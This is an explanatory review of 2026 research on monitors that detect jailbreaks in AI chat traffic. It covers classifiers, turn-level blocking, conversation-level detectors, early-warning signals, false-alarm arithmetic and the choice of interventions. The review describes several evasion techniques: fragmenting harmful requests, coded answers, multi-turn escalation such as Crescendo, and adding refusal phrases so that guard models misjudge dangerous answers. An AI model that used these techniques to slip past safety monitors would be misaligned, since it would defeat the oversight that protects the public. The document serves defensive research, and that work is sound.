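Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked the user's message and the model's answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers got around it by scattering the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that made sense only alongside the question. Such tricks can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions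 fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Both attacks split up the request and disguised the answer, though not in a code that depended on the question.

Anthropic's replacement, an exchange classifier, checks the answer in the context of the conversation while the model is still writing it. To compare the two systems, testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system and 2 in 226,000 against the new one.

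The rate fell by more than half, but the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 attempts would find two or fewer vulnerabilities about a fifth of the time.

The final version uses a probe on the model's own activations for a first check, which costs almost nothing. Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge each token before the rest of the answer exists. If two exchanges start identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, even though the opening is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the training error at each token t by

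w(t) = e^z(t) / (sum of e^z over all tokens)

where z is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens. With three scores of −2, −2 and 3, the last gets about 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate a harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, but pays heavily for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange.

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this version on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, meaning it did not affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. Some of those flags may have been correct, so false alarms affected at most 0.05% of traffic. The paper compares this with 0.38% for the system Anthropic published in 2025, but the paper's own implementation of that older design flagged only 0.073%, so the improvement may be much smaller than the first comparison suggests. The reduction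 in computing overhead is clearer, since the new system needs 3.5% as much as the older one.

In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version, but no method that worked on all eight questions. They could invent their own attacks, so the test covered unfamiliar methods. It doesn't measure recall on real traffic, because nobody knows how many attacks that traffic contained. Experts outside the bounty program did find methods that worked on all the questions against an earlier two-stage version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

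These results cover a narrow range of subjects. A classifier for theft or fraud would have to handle many more harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Checking the answer as the model writes it keeps the wait short, but the user may already have read part of the answer when the system stops it.

### Deciding when to intervene

A monitor that can use the whole conversation still has to decide when to block it. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to find the earliest turn at which answering would give the user enough information to carry out a harmful aim. Their monitor, TurnGate, receives the conversation so far, the new message and the model's planned answer, then either delivers that answer or replaces it with a refusal.

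For a harmful aim g, the right turn to block is

t* = the first turn t at which Suff(x(t), g) = 1

where x(t) is everything the monitor receives at turn t, and Suff is 1 if that information would be enough for a capable person to achieve g. If this never happens, t* is infinite. The same user messages can lead to different values of t*, because one model might give precise instructions where another gives only an overview. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that a monitor limited to the user's messages must either block too much or miss some harmful answers.

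Their objective distinguishes between five outcomes.

| Conversation | When the monitor blocks | Effect on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Never | Reward |
| Harmless | At any turn | Penalty for a false alarm |
| Harmful | At t* | Reward |
| Harmful | After t*, or never | Penalty for a miss |
| Harmful | Before t* | Penalty that can shrink as the block gets closer to t* |

One version multiplies the penalty for blocking early by 1 − (turn blocked / t*). If t* is 6, the monitor receives half the full early penalty for blocking at turn 3 and a sixth for blocking at turn 5. This favors waiting, which is useful when a curious user and an attacker start with the same questions, but risky if Suff is wrong by even one turn.

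To get training data, Shen and colleagues ran an automated attack that tries many branches of a conversation and recorded the turn at which it had first collected enough information. They paired the successful attacks with harmless conversations that use similar technical terms. The dataset has 8,000 dialogues of each kind, but they come from only 400 harmful and 400 harmless starting points in chemistry and cybersecurity. Dialogues from the same starting point are probably similar, so the effective sample is smaller than 16,000.

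Shen and colleagues report that TurnGate, built from a 4-billion-parameter model, detects harmful intent much better than existing monitors and keeps over-refusal low. They also report that it works on other subjects, attack programs and target models. These results count as a test of unfamiliar attacks, though all the attacks were automated.

Better training can't remove one difficulty with t*, which is that it depends on the user's knowledge and aims as well as the text. An expert needs less information than a beginner, and anyone may already have part of it from a web search or another chat. Two users with different aims can also have identical conversations, and t* would then be infinite for the harmless user and finite for the attacker. Because the monitor receives the same text in both cases, it can only decide whether the information is too dangerous to give to either user.

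In the main design, a block also ends the conversation, but an attacker could start again in a new chat. TurnGate needs the complete answer before it decides, so the user has to wait for the model to finish writing.

### Scoring the whole conversation

Other monitors estimate how likely the whole conversation is to be an attack. *THRD* (2026) describes one such defense and reports that checks on individual messages did fairly well against an attack called Tempest but were weaker against X-Teaming, which coordinates its escalation across messages. Whether a tester needs a conversation-level monitor may therefore depend on the attack.

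The simplest approach is to average the risk of all the messages, but this can hide a single high-risk message. A conversation with nine messages at a risk of 0.1 and one at 0.9 averages 0.18, lower than a conversation with every message at 0.2. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) criticizes conversation-level defenses for reducing everything to a single score. Its alternative checks the user's intent, the context and the consistency of the conversation before the model answers, then checks the answer. Any of the four checks can block the reply. This avoids averaging but can add false alarms. If each check independently flagged 1% of harmless conversations, together they would flag almost 4%.

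A hierarchical detector from June 2026 uses a small language model to convert each message into a list of numbers, and a second network that compares the messages and can refer back to individual words. The developers trained it on 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038 others. It caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the harmless conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a detector on the same test, caught 78.3% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. When the developers replaced the second network with a simple average over messages, their detector caught 75.6% and wrongly flagged 4.6%.

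A detector can have high overall recall and still miss most attacks of one type. This detector missed roughly 463 of the 5,856 jailbreaks in the test. Of those jailbreaks, 729 were harmless conversations with one harmful message inserted late, and about 1,300 were synthetic gradual escalations. The misses could therefore include more than 60% of the late insertions, or about a third of the synthetic escalations. Late insertions are some cause for concern because the training data included only 903 of them, compared with 4,986 conversations in the gradual-escalation category. A tester should ask for recall on each type of attack before relying on such a detector.

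The developers removed test conversations that overlapped with the training data, but most of the attack types appear in both sets. The results therefore apply mainly to new examples of attack types the detector was trained on. This training may also explain some of the detector's advantage over Claude, which had no such training.

The detector decides after the user's latest message and ignores the answer that follows. It can therefore act before the model starts to answer, but it has the limitation that Shen and colleagues describe. It also keeps only the 24 most recent turns, so a hostile remark at the start of a long conversation will eventually drop out.

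### Early signs in a conversation's path

It would be better to recognize an attack before the model reveals anything dangerous. In *PsychoPass*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) look for early signs in the path of a conversation. They turn each message into a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, then measure features of the path through these points, such as its length and whether it doubles back.

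The data consisted of 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four models, 69.6% of them successful. A simple classifier distinguished the successful attacks from the failed ones with an AUC of 0.99, but nearly all of its accuracy came from the number of turns. A failed attack always used all eight turns, while a successful one stopped as soon as it worked, after 3.3 turns on average.

When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns, the AUC fell to 0.65–0.70, and with the first two it was 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a standard guard model, did no better than chance with the first four turns. The path seems to contain only a little early information. In the six-turn comparison, the classifiers caught 66–69% of successful attacks, and only 29–32% of their flags were correct.

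All the conversations in this study were attacks, so a false alarm here means flagging an attack that later failed. The best-performing classifier flagged about 40% of those. How often it would flag an ordinary user is unknown.

The equal-length comparison also leaves out most of the successful attacks. Going by the published counts, only about 640 of roughly 5,200 lasted six turns or more. The early-warning result so far applies to attacks that took unusually long to succeed, but a developer would most need a warning about the fast ones. Ozmen and Majumdar tested only Crescendo, and they say it is still an open question whether the signs carry over to other attacks.

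### When a guard model has the same weakness

Training on trigger words can make a chat model refuse harmless requests, and the guard model that protects it can be just as sensitive to surface wording. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used training set for guard models that contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "harmless". A guard model trained on this data could learn to treat any answer with a refusal phrase as safe, even if the rest is dangerous.

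To test this, the researchers added a short refusal phrase to harmful answers and changed nothing else. They tried nine guard models and counted a failure if any of three phrases changed the verdict from harmful to harmless. The worst guard failed on 37.7% of the harmful answers when the phrase came at the start, compared with 0.7% when the added sentences were unrelated or neutral. That guard had caught 67.4% of the unaltered answers, so the phrases could cut its recall to about 30%. On another test set, with the phrase at the end, it failed on 59.4%.

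Two guards trained on a wider variety of safe answers, including explanations and redirections, were less prone to this error. They failed on about 5%, hardly more than with the control sentences. In the other seven, Feng and colleagues found and disabled a small share of the internal components associated with the error. This lowered the average failure rate from 16.4% to 3.4% and left performance on ordinary answers about the same.

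The problem could especially affect safe-completions, because a model trained this way often declines part of a request and helps with the rest. If the help is dangerous, the refusal next to it might lead the guard to approve the answer. A judge model with the same weakness would also make safe-completion training look more successful than it is. A tester can check for this weakness by adding refusal phrases to known harmful answers and counting how many verdicts change.

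### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 conversations are attacks, and that a monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, or 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, which is 0.94%. In general, if a share q of conversations are attacks,

share of flags that are correct = q × recall / [q × recall + (1 − q) × false-alarm rate]

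The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, again with 100 attacks in 1,000,000 conversations. The last row uses the hierarchical detector's test results.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 92.1% | 2.8% | 92 | 27,997 | 0.3% |

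In the hierarchical detector's own test, 95.9% of its flags were correct, because 42% of the test conversations were jailbreaks. If attacks were as rare as in the table, more than 99% of its flags would be wrong. Raising recall would hardly help, because even if a monitor caught every attack, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct if its false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

The low false-alarm rates that a company needs are also hard to verify. If a monitor flags none of n independent harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms. These conversations should come from real users, because Sheta and colleagues' gradient detector raised far more false alarms on real conversations than on synthetic ones.

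### Refusing, asking a question or sending a case to review

Whether to refuse after a flag depends on how serious the harm would be. If p is the chance that a flag is correct, refusing is worthwhile when

p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost of refusing a harmless user)

For refusing to be worthwhile in the example with a 1% false-alarm rate, a correct refusal would have to prevent about 105 times as much harm as a mistaken one causes. Refusing may be reasonable for instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon. It is much harder to justify for a question about shoplifting, particularly if the answer is easy to find elsewhere, because refusing then prevents little harm.

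Asking a question inconveniences a harmless user less than refusing does, but an attacker can lie in reply. A small model refused fewer of Kwon's ambiguous requests when they included an innocent purpose, and a false claim would presumably have worked just as well. A model therefore shouldn't treat the user's explanation as permission to give dangerous details. A question is more useful for finding out what kind of help the user needs. Someone who says he owns a shop can get advice on spotting theft, which is a reasonable answer even if he is lying.

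The model can also answer in general terms and leave out the operational details, as safe-completion training encourages. The user then loses some detail in a false alarm instead of the whole answer, so a company can accept more false alarms.

If each case took five minutes, people would need about 840 hours to review the 10,094 flags, or nearly nine hours for each attack found. A second automated check with the same 95% recall and 1% false-alarm rate would leave about 90 attacks and 100 false alarms for people to review, provided its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's.

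However, two monitors with similar training will probably make some of the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. They think this is why combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. A company that adds a second monitor should measure how often that monitor repeats the first one's errors.

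A reviewer who sees a conversation after it has ended can't take back the answer, but can look at the user's other chats, which may reveal an attacker who starts a new chat after each refusal. Repeated flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag, but not as strong as they would be if false alarms were independent. A chemist or security researcher may set off the same false alarm every day through legitimate work, so a rule that suspends an account after a fixed number of flags would affect such users most.
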